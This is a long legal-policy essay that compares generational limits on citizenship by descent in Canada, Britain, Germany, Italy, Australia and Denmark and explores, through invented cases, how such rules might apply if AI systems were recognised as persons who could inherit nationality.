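Shawn Davis Mooney, an American veteran, had moved to Victoria and was sponsoring his husband for permanent residence. He had used a lawyer and submitted 114 pages of evidence. CP24's *Minister says ‘lost Canadians’ must prove link to Canada in each generation* (2026) reports that he was no longer sure whether he could work. Three days after the letters, the immigration minister, Lena Metlege Diab, told Parliament that applicants had to prove their link to Canada in every generation and that "genealogy websites are not enough".

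Marin objected that the provincial archives of Quebec and Ontario themselves send people to sites such as Ancestry.ca for old records. Baxter (2026) reported in *Lawyer rejects minister’s claims about rules on citizenship-by-descent claims* that the department's own checklist required only colour copies. It also accepted census, baptismal and hospital records for ancestors who lived before modern birth certificates. In March, however, an official had warned lawyers that Ancestry records might cause difficulty and that the department might ask for certified copies.

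The genealogist Kendra Gaede sensibly said that a website can be a good place to find a record, but the applicant still has to identify the archive that holds the original. The department was entitled to insist on this. Recalling certificates from people who had followed its checklist was much harder to justify, especially as it had reviewed their evidence before issuing the certificates.

A week later the department began reversing its order to surrender certificates. Bridget Burnett, who was about to move from Colorado to Vancouver Island with her family, had relied partly on a certified census record showing that her great-grandfather was Canadian. She, her mother and her son all received emails confirming their citizenship. According to CP24's *Ottawa reverses order to surrender some 'lost Canadian' citizenship certificates* (2026), the department had written to "a few dozen" people.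 It was reviewing about 4,100 claims and had temporarily stopped finalising certificates under the new law, but would suspend existing ones only if it found a problem.

The department also tightened its instructions. CIC News' *Canada just changed what counts as proof of citizenship by descent* (2026) reported that applicants now need authentic and verifiable documents for every generation, generally from the office that registered each event.

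Checking every generation makes sense because small doubts add up. A woman who claims citizenship through a great-great-grandmother from Quebec has to prove four parent-child links and one birth in Canada. If each of these five facts is 95% certain and any errors are independent, her whole claim is only about 77% certain.

### Records of days and parentage

The day count needs different evidence. The government's examples are border records, school enrolment records or transcripts, and proof of residence. Roy could be missing several years of these records and still pass.

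Fraser's presence in Canada is harder to prove. Her transcripts and lease show that she studied and had a home in Montreal, but not whether she flew to New York for a long weekend in October. Since five days' absence would undo her extra week, she needs records of every entry and exit. A server log of her computer work can show that somebody used her account on a certain day, but usually not that she was in Canada at the time.

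Fraser's system also needs proof of its parentage. An existence certificate would link the system to Fraser, and ordinary birth certificates would link Fraser to her mother and her mother to Winnipeg. The existence certificate would be only as reliable as the evidence behind it. A company's web page naming the developer, like an entry on a genealogy site, can help someone find the original record but can't replace it. A signed record of who was responsible for the system, made when it was built and kept by a public registry, would be better evidence.

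Owen's claim depends on three days in December, so he would have to prove the date of the first run. Computers record times to the second, but their owners can change the clock or edit the logs. The data centre's operator would be a more independent witness, unless Owen owns the data centre. He could also have sent a registry the finished model's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it, on the day of the run. The hash would prove that the model existed by then, and the operator's log could show that it was running.

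No such registry existed in December 2025. Owen would have to rely on whatever records he and the data centre happened to keep, much as Burnett relied on a census taker's note about her great-grandfather.

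## Generation limits in Britain, Germany, Italy and elsewhere

Canada ended its generational limit in 2025, the same year Italy adopted one. Britain has had a limit since 1983 and Germany since 2000. The Italian, British and German limits are milder than the rule the Ontario court struck down, because a family that reaches the limit usually still has some way to get citizenship for its children.

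### Britain

Under section 2 of the *British Nationality Act 1981*, a child born abroad is British if either parent is a British citizen "otherwise than by descent". Most people born or naturalised in Britain belong to this group. Someone who was born abroad and inherited citizenship from a parent is normally a citizen by descent, and cannot automatically pass citizenship to a child also born abroad.

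Suppose Helen Marsh was born in Lyon to a father from Leeds. Her parents took her to Leeds when she was five. At thirty she moved back to Lyon, where she had a son, Paul, with a French husband. Paul would not be British at birth, although his mother spent 25 years in Leeds. Claire Roy's child would have been in the same position under Canada's old limit.

But Helen can apply to register Paul as a citizen under section 3(2). Her own father was British otherwise than by descent, and before Paul's birth she had spent three years in Britain with no more than 270 days away. She has until Paul turns eighteen to apply. If she meets the conditions, officials have to register him, whereas the Canadian minister could choose whether to grant citizenship.

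Britain requires about 825 days in the country, fewer than Canada's 1,095, but they must all fall within one three-year period, so someone who spent only summers there would not qualify.

Registration under section 3(2) extends citizenship by only one generation. Paul becomes a citizen by descent, and a child he has in France cannot use the same route because Helen, the child's grandparent, was also a citizen by descent. Under section 3(5), if Paul and his parents move back to Britain and live there for three years while he is a child, he can register as a citizen otherwise than by descent and later pass citizenship to his children wherever they are born. A family planning such a move has reason to wait before registering a child, because someone who is already British cannot register again.

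Britain also makes an exception for parents working abroad in Crown service, such as diplomats and soldiers, if the government recruited them in Britain. Their children are British at birth and do not count as citizens by descent. (The original Act had a similar rule for staff of the European Community's institutions.) A British diplomat's daughter born in Nairobi could pass citizenship to a child born in Lima without ever having lived in Britain. A clerk the embassy hired locally would not qualify, although American law counts such work toward its parental residence requirement.

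### Germany

Under section 4(4) of Germany's Nationality Act, a child born abroad does not inherit German citizenship if the German parent was born abroad after 31 December 1999 and lives abroad, according to German Embassy Nicosia's *Important information for German citizens born abroad*. The German Foreign Office says that if both parents are German, the limit applies only when both meet these conditions. The limit does not apply to a child who would otherwise be stateless.

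Parents can avoid the limit by applying within a year of the birth to have it entered in a German register. The child is then German retroactively from birth, as the German Missions in the United States explain in *German Citizenship Acquired through Notification of Birth Occurring Abroad*. The parent need never have been to Germany.

A family in Chile could therefore remain German for two hundred years by filing an application after every birth. If one couple forgets, their child is not German and has no German citizenship to pass on. The German rule requires parents to want the citizenship enough to apply for it, whereas the British one also requires them to have lived in the country. Applying is a modest demand, but a deadline is hard on people who have never heard of it, as Canadians who lost their citizenship at 28 discovered. Few Germans have faced the deadline so far, because the oldest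 parents it can affect are 26.

### Italy's reform of 2025

Italy had no generational limit until March 2025. According to *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis* (Scotti, 2026), about 27 million citizens left the country between 1870 and 1970, and roughly half never came back. Many settled in countries in the Americas where their children were citizens by birthplace, but the children were usually Italian citizens too. The government estimated that more than 60 million people had Italian ancestry, slightly more than the population of Italy.

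Most of these people never asked Italy to recognise them as citizens, but a growing number did. The number of Italian citizens living abroad rose from about 4.5 million in December 2013 to 6.4 million in December 2024. People born abroad accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.9 million increase.

The government issued a decree-law on 28 March 2025, and Parliament converted it, with changes, into Law 74 on 23 May. Its central provision, article 3-bis, applies to anyone who was born abroad and holds another citizenship. Italian law now treats such a person as never having become Italian, even if they were born decades before the reform, unless one of these conditions applies:

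- They had applied for recognition by the end of 27 March 2025, or had received an appointment to do so, and their claim succeeds under the old rules.
- A parent or grandparent has only Italian citizenship, or had only Italian citizenship at death.
- A parent lived in Italy for two continuous years after becoming a citizen and before the child's birth.

The second condition is a poor measure of ties to Italy. If two sisters left Naples for Buenos Aires and only one became an Argentine citizen, her grandchildren cannot inherit Italian citizenship through her, but her sister's grandchildren can inherit it through her sister. A grandmother who has spent her whole life in Milan does not count if she is also a Swiss citizen.

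Young children can also become Italian by declaration. If a parent is an Italian citizen by birth, the parents can declare within three years of the child's birth that they want the child to be Italian; the legislature first allowed only one year. The procedure resembles German registration, but the child becomes a citizen through the declaration and not by birth. As the law is worded, the child therefore could not later use the same procedure for their own children.

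Most of those affected had no warning of the change. CP24's *The global battle for Italian citizenship rights just got a potential lifeline* (2026) reported that many had already spent thousands of dollars on family research and legal fees.

### Three rulings in a year

Four Italian courts had already challenged the old law, arguing that unlimited descent gave citizenship to people with no real tie to Italy. In July 2025 the Constitutional Court declined to impose a limit. It reasoned that the constitution does not define the Italian people and that the legislature has especially wide discretion to decide who belongs to it. Judges can intervene only if a rule is clearly unreasonable or disproportionate, or relies on criteria foreign to the constitution.

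The new law came before the Corte costituzionale in a case about eight Venezuelans descended from a man born in Turin in 1837. They had filed their claim on 28 March 2025, one day after the deadline. The court ruled against them in *Sentenza n. 63* (2026), published on 30 April.

The court's main argument was about democracy. When Italy adopted unlimited descent in 1865, only about 2% of the population could vote, so citizenship carried little political power. Now every adult citizen can vote, and laws passed in 2000 and 2001 gave citizens abroad their own seats in Parliament. The court described the people as a "community of political destinies", whose members make decisions together and live with the results. Voters with no connection to Italy could decide an election or referendum and escape the consequences, and other citizens would then see the outcome as imposed by outsiders.

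This justifies a limit for future births, but the Venezuelans objected that the law was retroactive. The court agreed but denied that the law revoked anyone's citizenship. People already recognised as Italian kept their status, and the others had never been able to use the rights that came with it. A law covering only future births would also have left millions of existing claims untouched. The court added that the reform was at least partly foreseeable, because members of Parliament had proposed limits in October 2024. It also noted that descendants of Italians could now get work permits outside the usual quotas and naturalise after two years' residence instead of three.

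The point about existing claims is strong. The distinction between recognised and unrecognised citizens is weaker, because the court accepted that a child of an Italian acquires citizenship at birth. Recognition, like a Canadian citizenship certificate, confirms a status the person already has. It is also unfair to hold a lack of recognition against someone who asked a consulate for an appointment and never got one. The court left that question open because the Venezuelans had not asked for an appointment.

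On 23 July the same judges partly changed course. In *Ordinanza n. 147* (2026), the Corte costituzionale asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law forbids article 3-bis. Anyone who is not Italian loses the EU citizenship that comes with being Italian, and the EU court requires states to consider the consequences for each individual before taking EU citizenship away. Courts in Mantua and Campobasso had sent the judges new cases, including one about a boy in Brazil. An Italian court had recognised his mother as a citizen on 11 April 2025, two weeks after the deadline, but the registrar of a small town near Mantua refused to record his birth because of the new law.

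The Italian judges still believed that those precedents covered only people whose citizenship a state had recognised. They referred the question because the parties had asked again and the EU court has the final say on EU law. Scotti found the change surprising, since three months earlier the court had thought the answer clear enough not to ask. The Italian proceedings are suspended, and article 3-bis remains in force, until the EU court replies. It does not appear to have replied by early December 2026.

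If the April ruling survives, it could matter to a state that recognised AI systems and later regretted it. Systems built years earlier might have inherited citizenship without anyone registering them. By the court's reasoning, a legislature could treat those systems as never having been citizens, as long as it exempted any already recognised.

### Australia and Denmark

Under the Australian Citizenship Act 2007, a parent born in Australia can pass on citizenship without having spent a minimum time there. A parent who is a citizen by descent must have spent a total of two years in Australia. The child becomes a citizen only once an application is approved, and the parent's time counts up to the date of that application. An Australian in Ruth Keller's position, 27 days short when the child was born, could finish the two years and then apply. The two-year requirement does not apply to a child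 who has never had any nationality.

In 2023 the EU court ruled on Denmark's retention requirement, under which Danes born abroad can lose their citizenship at 22. It held that they must have a reasonable time to ask for an individual assessment of what the loss would mean for them. If the loss is disproportionate, they must be able to keep their citizenship or recover it retroactively. The Campobasso court relied on this judgment when it challenged the Italian law, which gave people no such period.

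Italy's Constitutional Court described the country's old law as an isolated case and cited limits in Britain, France, Germany and Spain. The French limit applies to families who have lived abroad for over half a century without acting or being treated as French. In Spain, some citizens born abroad to a parent also born abroad must declare within three years of reaching adulthood that they want to remain Spanish. But the court overstated the contrast, since Poland and Hungary, for example, still let citizenship descend through any number of generations.

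### One developer under five laws

No state applies these laws to AI systems, but an invented case shows how they might work. Marta Lind was born in Buenos Aires in 2001, which makes her an Argentine citizen. Her mother was born in another country and has only ever held that country's nationality. Lind inherited it, but she has always lived in Argentina and has never visited her mother's country.

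On 1 June 2026 Lind first runs an AI system in a data centre in Buenos Aires. Suppose her mother's country recognises the system as a person and Lind as its only parent, while Argentina still treats it as property. The table compares the system with a human child born to Lind in Argentina on the same day.

| Mother's country | Lind's child | Lind's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not a citizen, because Lind has not lived there for three years | Can register, because it was born stateless |
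| Germany | A citizen only if Lind applies within a year to register the birth | A citizen at birth, because it would otherwise be stateless |
| Italy | A citizen at birth, because the grandmother has only Italian citizenship | A citizen at birth, because it has no other citizenship |
| Australia | Cannot become a citizen by descent until Lind has spent two years there | Can become a citizen on application, because it has never had a nationality |
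| Denmark | Not a citizen, because Lind lost her own citizenship at 22 | Not a citizen, for the same reason |

The AI system does as well as the child or better under every law. The child is Argentine from birth, so exceptions for stateless children don't help it. The system has no nationality unless it inherits one, and the first four laws all make allowances for statelessness. If Argentina also recognised AI systems and gave them citizenship by birthplace, Lind's system would get the same results as the child.

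These exceptions have limits. The British one lets Lind's system register only because Lind's mother was a citizen otherwise than by descent. If Lind's grandmother had been the last member of the family born in Britain, Lind would probably not be British. Article 3-bis could stop an Italian claim by treating the developer as never having been Italian. In the Danish case, the developer loses citizenship before building the system, so the system has no Danish parent, and an exception for stateless children does not change that.

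### The duty to prevent statelessness

Many of these exceptions reflect a treaty set out in the *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (1961) from UNHCR, the United Nations' refugee agency. The Convention took effect in December 1975 and binds only the states that have joined it, now about eighty, including Britain, Germany, Italy, Australia, Canada and Denmark. The United States has not joined, so its lack of an exception for stateless children born abroad does not breach the Convention.

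Article 1 places the main duty on the country of birth, which must give its nationality to a person born on its territory who would otherwise be stateless, either automatically or on application. If the country requires an application, it can set conditions, including up to five years' residence immediately before applying. Article 3 treats a birth on a ship as having happened in the state whose flag the ship flies, and a birth on an aircraft as having happened in the state where the aircraft is registered.

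When a person is born outside the territory of every member state, Article 4 places the duty on the state of which a parent was a national at the time. If Claire Roy had a stateless child in Singapore, which has not joined, Canada would have to offer the child citizenship. If she had the child in Norway, which has joined, Norway would have the main responsibility.

But a state can fulfil its duty under article 4 without making the child a citizen at birth. It may require an application and up to three years' residence, as long as it does not set the age limit below 23. Canada's special grant for stateless children closely follows these terms. A state can therefore comply with the Convention and still leave the child with the difficulty Weinmann identified, of getting into the country.

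Germany and Italy go further than article 4 requires, since their limits never apply to a child with no other nationality. Britain waives the requirement of three years' residence by the parent for stateless children in the first generation that its limit excludes. A stateless child of a British parent in a later generation generally has to live in Britain or a British overseas territory for three years before registering.

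### Whether an AI system could be stateless

The Convention does not define "person". Under international law, the words of a treaty have their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context here is plainly human, because the Convention refers to parents, marriage, abandoned infants and prison sentences. Companies are legal persons almost everywhere, yet nobody treats one as a stateless person under the Convention.

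States could in time agree that the word "person" also covers AI systems, but one state could not decide this for the others. If the United States recognised Keller's system as a person, Norway would not have to give it Norwegian nationality merely because she first ran it there.

National law could produce a different result. The German exception applies to a "child", and the British one to a "person" born stateless. If a legislature recognised an AI system as its developer's child and changed nothing else, the system would probably fall within those exceptions. The legislature might not intend this, since nobody drafted the exceptions with software in mind.

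Only persons can be stateless, and every state still treats AI systems as objects, so today's systems are not stateless. A system would become stateless if a state recognised it as a person but neither that state nor any other made it a citizen. An existence certificate on its own would grant that recognition without citizenship.

A stateless person may have no passport, no legal work and no country that must let them in. They may also spend years in immigration detention because no state will accept them. Much of this would not affect an AI system, because it needs no visa to answer a question from another country and its developer can move it by copying a file.

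The loss of diplomatic protection could matter more. Suppose Keller's system is running in Norway and the Norwegian authorities order its deletion. While Keller owns the system, the United States can object on her behalf because she is American. If both countries recognised the system as a person, she would no longer own it, and the United States could not protect it as a national because it did not inherit her citizenship. The United Nations' International Law Commission has proposed that a state may protect a stateless person who lives there lawfully and habitually, but for this system that state would be Norway, which ordered the deletion.

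## Whether the limits would stop nationality passing to systems built offshore

A developer who grew up in a country and later built an AI system abroad would usually meet that country's conditions easily, and the system would inherit the developer's nationality. Cases as close as those of Ruth Keller, who missed the American requirement by 27 days, and Nadia Fraser, who missed the Canadian one by three, would be uncommon. The limits would have more effect in the next generation, when an AI citizen built a system of its own.

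No legislature or court has considered either case. These results come from applying the rules for humans by analogy, and they depend on the assumptions already made about persons, parents and births.

### Which developers could pass on nationality

An American who lives in the United States from birth to the age of sixteen has met the five-year rule for life, so the rule would not stop nationality passing to systems they build in Singapore fifty years later, even if they never go back. Canada and Britain require no period of residence from a citizen born there. Germany's limit does not affect a parent born in Germany.

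The American rule would exclude people who left too early, like the developer who moved away from Ohio at fifteen, and people raised abroad who have only visited. It could also exclude some recent immigrants. Immigrants normally need five years' continuous residence to become citizens, but section 1427 of the U.S. Code requires them to be physically present for only half of that time. An engineer from Bangalore who travels constantly for work could therefore become a citizen after about thirty months in the country, but would need another thirty to meet the parental requirement. Earlier years as a student would count toward that requirement, so the gap mainly affects people who arrived recently and are often away. Canada has no such gap, because new citizens can pass citizenship to a child born abroad as soon as the day after they naturalize.

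### How many systems could inherit from one developer

None of these laws limits how many children can inherit citizenship from one parent. Section 1401(g) of the U.S. Code, in *Nationality at Birth and Collective Naturalization* (2023), requires the parent to have spent five years in the country before "the birth of such person", and the same five years count for a tenth child as well as a first. Legislatures had no reason to add a cap, because human families are small. If an emigrant and all their descendants had three children each, it would take four generations to reach one with 81 citizens, while a developer could build more than 81 systems in a day.

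The assumption that a copy has no separate claim rules out the easiest way of doing this, but it leaves others. Suppose a company finishes the long first stage of training and then, before putting the model into service, refines it into a thousand slightly different versions, such as one for tax questions in Ohio and another for tax questions in Indiana. Each version completes its own training and then runs for the first time, so there are a thousand births and the country gains a thousand citizens. If the company had launched a general version first and adapted it afterwards, the thousand versions would be copies or updates of one existing person, and the country would gain only one citizen.

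Without the rule on copies, the number of new citizens would be even harder to control. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If each sub-agent counted as a new person, a single task could create up to 100 US citizens.

Paperwork would not limit the numbers much. The Congressional Research Service put the fee for a Consular Report of Birth Abroad at $100 in 2022, so a thousand reports would have cost $100,000, and a child is a citizen whether or not anyone files one. A better deterrent is the written promise an unmarried American father must make to support his child until the age of eighteen. If Congress required the same of every lone developer, Keller might owe each of a thousand systems eighteen years of electricity and computing time. But the statute doesn't require the father to show that he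 could keep his promise.

### When a system builds its successor

Suppose an American AI system builds another system in Ireland, and the law lets the certificate name the first system as the parent.

No one can meet the American rule before turning 16, because two of the parent's five years must come after the age of 14. A system first run in 2027 could not pass on its citizenship until 2043. This minimum age is a by-product of the two numbers in the statute, not something Congress chose, and it has changed with them. The law of 1940 required five years after the age of 16, which made the minimum 21, and the law of 1952 lowered it to 19. The present minimum hardly affects human families, since very few people have children before they are 16, but it would decide nearly every case in which the parent was an AI system.

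Canada has no minimum age, but a Canadian system born abroad would need 1,095 days in Canada before it could pass on its citizenship, so it would have to be about three years old. A system first run in Montreal would not need any time there and could pass on its citizenship the same day. An American system first run in Oregon would still have to wait sixteen years, because the American rule also applies to citizens born in the United States.

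Few AI systems stay in use for that long. Suppose Ana Ortiz, an invented developer who lived in California until she was thirty, first runs system A in Dublin on 1 January 2027. A builds its replacement, B, which first runs in Dublin on 1 July, and a new system follows every six months. Each new system's certificate names the previous system as its parent.

A is American because of Ortiz's years in California, but B is not, because A is only 181 days old and has never been in the United States. B has no American citizenship to pass on, so neither C nor any later system in the series can inherit it, even if B moves to Oregon.

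If Ortiz had instead been born and raised in another country with a limit on descent, the result would depend partly on whether Ireland gave the systems Irish nationality. The table shows the first system in the series that would not receive nationality.

| Ortiz's country | If the systems have no other nationality | If Ireland makes them Irish at birth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | B | B |
| Canada | B | B |
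| Britain | C, although B has to register | B |
| Germany | None | B, unless someone registers its birth within a year |
| Italy | None | C |
| Australia | None, if someone applies for each system | B |
| Denmark | None | None |

The left-hand column is generous because of the exceptions for stateless children. Canada's special grant would come too late for B, which would need to live in Canada for three years first but would be replaced after six months.

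In the right-hand column, the limits work more as their drafters intended. In the Italian case, B still qualifies because its grandparent, Ortiz, holds only Italian citizenship. C does not qualify, because its parent and grandparent are both Italian-Irish and neither has lived in Italy for two years.

Denmark's rule would never stop nationality passing from one system to the next, because its retention requirement takes effect at the age of 22. By the time A reached that age, more than forty successors would have inherited Danish nationality. Canadian families could use a similar gap before 2009, but only once a generation.

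### Naming a human again

If B's certificate names Ortiz as a parent, however, B is American, because it has a human parent who lived in California for thirty years. The same is true of C, D and every other system that names her. If she continues for forty years, she will be the parent of eighty American systems. Generational limits will not stop this, because every one of those systems will be in the first generation born abroad.

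Whether Ortiz could honestly be called the parent depends on how much of the work she does. Earlier in 2026, Arbel and colleagues cited software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours as an example of what AI systems could complete. They also cited a March 2025 finding by the evaluator METR that the length of tasks AI agents complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months, and they noted that more recent data suggested every four months. If the length doubled every four months, five hours would become 2,000, or about a year of one person's work, in just under three years.

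Building a leading model takes far more than a year of one person's work, so for now a company can truthfully name a human as the parent. That might be much harder by the time D first runs, in July 2028. Ortiz might have only approved the budget and pressed a key. But a company that wanted American systems would still have a reason to put her name on the certificate, and the existing limits give a registrar no rule for how much work makes someone a parent.

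Even if the certificate named A as B's parent, section 1433 might let B apply for naturalisation by relying on the years that Ortiz, as its grandparent, spent in the United States. The obstacles Keller faced, such as lawful entry and legal custody, would remain. C could not use this route either way, because its grandparent is A.

Naming two parents on the certificate would weaken the American limit more, because the easier rule for two citizen parents would apply. It requires only that one of them has had a residence in the United States. If Congress let two American AI systems be co-parents, the rule might be met if one of them had been based in Oregon for a few months, and the sixteen-year wait would disappear. If Ortiz and A were the co-parents, Ortiz's childhood home would be enough by itself.

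### Where an AI system is physically present

Once an AI system is the parent, officials have to count the days it has spent in the country instead of a human's. The American rule counts physical presence, but software has no body in the ordinary sense, so a legislature or court would have to decide whether the system is present where its servers are, where its users are, where a robot it controls is, or nowhere.

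Suppose a developer who is both American and Canadian first runs an AI system in Dublin on 31 December 2026, and the system inherits both citizenships. Starting the next day, its operator runs it in Montreal from January to June each year and in Oregon from July to December. It has users in both countries every day. It also controls a robot that never leaves a warehouse in Halifax, Nova Scotia.

| What counts as presence | When it reaches 1,095 days in Canada | When it meets the American rule |
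|---|---|---|
| Its servers | 7 January 2033 | End of 2044, at eighteen |
| Its users | 30 December 2029 | End of 2042, at sixteen |
| Its robot | 30 December 2029 | Never |
| Nothing | Never | Never |

Counting the servers comes closest to the words of the statutes. Alexander and colleagues point out that even a chatbot is physically real, because it runs on transistors in actual machines, but that a single instance can draw on servers in different cities or countries. If half of the chips are in Montreal and half in Oregon on the same day, an official could credit the system with half a day in each country, or with a full day in each, so that it accumulated two days for every one that passed. The State Department's method of counting hours for people who commute across the border doesn't help, because a commuter is only on one side at a time.

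The location of a system's servers is also little evidence of its ties to a country. Congress wanted parents to absorb American customs by living in the United States, but a system in an Oregon data centre might spend all of its time answering questions from Portugal. Its operator could move it to Norway overnight without any of its users noticing.

Counting users fits that purpose better, since a system that deals with Canadians all day has at least some contact with Canada. But it stretches "physically" well beyond its ordinary meaning. It also lets a system be in many places at once, so one with users in fifty countries would build up fifty years of presence every year.

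A robot has one location, so its time in a country is easy to count, but most AI systems don't have a robot. If a robot's presence were enough to meet a residence requirement, a developer in London could buy a cheap one, connect it to the system and store it in Halifax for three years.

On the last reading, no AI system could meet a presence requirement, even if it had always run in Oregon, so the five-year rule would bar all AI parents from passing on citizenship. Under the American retention rules that Congress abolished in 1978, officials could treat people as present if they had been unable to comply or had not known that they were citizens. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center explains that this leniency applied only to people trying to keep their own citizenship, not to parents trying to pass it on, so it would not support an AI parent's claim that compliance was impossible.

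The server reading seems the most likely to prevail, because it gives the word "physically" some meaning and relies on records that an official can check. If a system survives being switched off, a dormant system stored on a disk in Montreal would presumably count as present in the country, as a sleeping human does. A company could store A there for three years from January 2027 and then name it as a parent. Naming A would be dishonest if it had done none of the work, but A would still have the required days of physical presence.

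A two-AI certificate would raise the separate question of residence. A system that its operator moves each week to the cheapest data centre would be present but probably not resident, like a traveller who spends a year in hotels. A system that stayed in one Oregon building might have a residence, if a server can be a "dwelling place".

### Ways around the limits

The simplest way to avoid the limits on descent, and one open to Claire Roy, is to build the system offshore but run it for the first time at home. An American company could train a model in Norway, run it for an afternoon on a rented server in Oregon and then move it back. The developer would not have to meet a residence requirement or even be American. If the law treated the end of training as the birth, the company could finish the training in Oregon instead.

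A company that could not do this, perhaps because a client's contract kept the system in Norway, might choose the system's parent carefully. If a team of 200 in Lisbon has one member who grew up in Chicago and 199 who have never been to the United States, and the certificate can name any of them, the company will name the one from Chicago. It might even name an American parent on the certificate for the United States and a Canadian parent on the certificate for Canada.

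Arbel and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. They expect developers and users to hide their connection to an AI system because it could make them liable for what the system does. Nationality would give some people a reason to exaggerate that connection. A legislature could discourage this by making the named parent responsible for harm the system causes, which might make the employee from Chicago less willing to sign.

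Human families rarely have such a choice, because biology and marriage usually settle who the parents are. According to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, when they don't, USCIS looks to the law of the relevant jurisdiction and will not decide a case while legal parentage is in dispute. For an AI system, there may be no dispute to alert an official, because all 200 people in Lisbon work for the company that filled in the form.

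Dates are easier to police than names. Keller could gain from a later date, but delay helps only a developer who is still accumulating days, and someone starting from nothing would have to wait five years under the American rule. Owen Fraser could gain from an earlier date, because backdating a system to before 15 December 2025 gets it past Canada's day count, but that becomes less believable as the technology improves. A registrar in 2030 should be suspicious of a certificate showing that an unusually capable system first ran in 2025.

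Some Americans abroad have found another route for their human children. Under section 320 of the Immigration and Nationality Act, a child under eighteen who lives permanently in the United States with a citizen parent automatically becomes a citizen. The parent does not need to have spent a minimum number of days in the country. In 2013 The Foreign Service Journal described a potential loophole in which parents who had not spent five years in the country could pretend that their children were immigrating. It blamed the loophole on the State Department's loose interpretation of the words "residing in".

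If Congress extended section 320 to AI systems, it would be easier to pretend to settle a system in the United States. Keller could move hers to Oregon, register it as an immigrant and bring it back to Norway once it was a citizen. She cannot do this now, because section 320 requires the child to be a lawful permanent resident and in the parent's custody.

Section 1401(f), which covers foundlings, might offer an even stranger way around the limits. It treats a person of unknown parentage found in the United States before the age of five as a citizen, unless someone shows before the person turns 21 that the birth took place elsewhere. A developer who had never spent a day in the United States could delete the records of a system's first run, move the system to an American server and let the authorities find it there. Congress wrote the rule for abandoned infants, who cannot have come far by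 themselves, whereas a system found on an American server could have come from anywhere.

### Systems that the limits would wrongly exclude

The limits can also keep out a system with close ties to the country. Suppose that a few days after Keller first runs her system in Norway, she moves it to a hospital in Cleveland. It works there for ten years, on the hospital's servers, and deals only with American doctors and patients. It is still foreign, because Keller was 27 days short of the residence requirement in July 2027. A system that Ortiz builds for a shipping firm in Singapore is American from its first run, although it has never had an American user or run on an American server.

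The same mismatch can arise in human families, but there the parent's past at least helps predict the child's future. A mother who grew up in Ohio and lives in Lisbon is likely to give her child some connection to Ohio through her language, her stories and visits from grandparents. An AI system, however, learns from a large body of text and from later training that refines its behaviour, and neither depends much on whether its developer spent five years in the United States or four.

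For human children, section 320 partly corrects the mistake. If Keller had a young son who moved with her to Cleveland as a permanent resident, he would become a citizen despite her missing 27 days. The hospital's system has no such remedy, and it would have none under the Canadian rule either. Even if Fraser's system of 1 June 2026 spent the rest of its existence in Winnipeg, she would still have been three days short when it first ran.

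### Which limits would work

According to the State Department's manual, the early American residence requirements were meant to prevent successive generations from living abroad and claiming the privileges of citizenship "while evading its duties". That aim is a reasonable standard for judging how well the limits would work for AI systems.

In the first generation, the American rule restricts only which developers can pass on citizenship. An American raised in Singapore cannot, but Ortiz can pass it to as many systems as she can build, wherever they run and whatever they do. Canada's rule excludes fewer people, because it sets no requirement for a developer born in Canada.

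In the second generation, the American rule would stop almost every claim as long as companies replaced their systems before the systems turned sixteen. The Canadian rule would only delay claims. A company could keep one old Canadian system in Montreal until it had 1,095 days, then name it as the parent of every later system, because the rule doesn't limit how many children a qualified parent can have, whether human or AI. After that one wait, the company could produce new Canadian systems abroad as often as it liked. The American rule has the same weakness, but the company would have to plan sixteen years ahead.

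Denmark's retention requirement would have almost no effect, because it applies at an age that few AI systems would reach. The German and Italian limits exempt people who would otherwise be stateless, so they would not apply to any AI system while other countries refused to recognise such systems. They would begin to restrict nationality only once AI citizenship became common.

All of these limits apply only to claims through descent, and they work only if officials know who the parent is. A company can avoid needing such a claim by renting a server for an afternoon, or it can choose whom to name as the parent on a form. Interpreting "physically present" to exclude software would stop AI parents from passing on citizenship. But it would not affect Ortiz's eighty systems, and it would prevent a system that had spent ten years in a Cleveland hospital from ever passing on American citizenship,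 even if it had been born there.

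## Choosing a limit that would suit AI systems

Every existing limit, if applied to AI systems, would let a single qualified developer pass nationality to any number of them. Whether a legislature should copy one of these limits or choose something else depends on what the limits are for.

### What the limits are meant to secure

The most familiar aim of such a limit is to ensure a real tie between citizen and country. The leading case concerned a naturalised adult, Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, soon after the Second World War began, he obtained citizenship of Liechtenstein, which waived its three-year residence requirement for him. He then returned to Guatemala, which arrested him as an enemy national in 1943 and later confiscated his property. Liechtenstein sued on his behalf, but in 1955 the International Court of Justice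 rejected the claim because he lacked a "genuine connection" to Liechtenstein.

The Nottebohm ruling let Guatemala disregard Friedrich Nottebohm's Liechtenstein citizenship but did not require Liechtenstein to revoke it. By analogy, a state could grant citizenship to a thousand AI systems that had never operated there, but other states might refuse to hear claims it brought on the systems' behalf.

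In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Malta, which had offered passports to foreigners who invested €750,000, bought or rented a home and spent a short time in the country. Strumia thinks the Court objected mainly to the scheme's commercial nature. The case did not concern citizenship by descent, so it leaves EU states free to recognise citizens who have never visited. A state that sold nationality for AI systems would face a much greater legal risk.

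A country also needs to govern itself, which is hard if the government can choose the voters. In *Cutting Genuine Links*, Bauböck and Paskalev (2016) describe how Viktor Orbán's government gave passports to more than 500,000 ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who voted overwhelmingly for him in 2014. In *Britons are applying for Irish citizenship to get an EU passport*, Honohan (2017) argues that citizenship passed down several generations becomes a real problem only when people who have never lived in the country get equal voting power.

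Officials must also be able to tell who is a citizen. Under a birthplace rule, they need to know little more than where a person was born. Titshaw (2026) points out in *Adding Family Complications to Birthright Citizenship* that a descent rule requires them to settle many more questions, including who counts as a parent. The State Department's instructions on parentage alone run to dozens of printed pages, and the department has changed its view on the subject at least twice in twelve years.

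The last aim is to limit how many people abroad can call on the state for help. Canada's evacuation of its citizens from Lebanon in 2006 drew attention to this concern. A state can usually choose whether to take up a citizen's dispute with another government, but it has to let its own citizens in.

### The case against inherited citizenship

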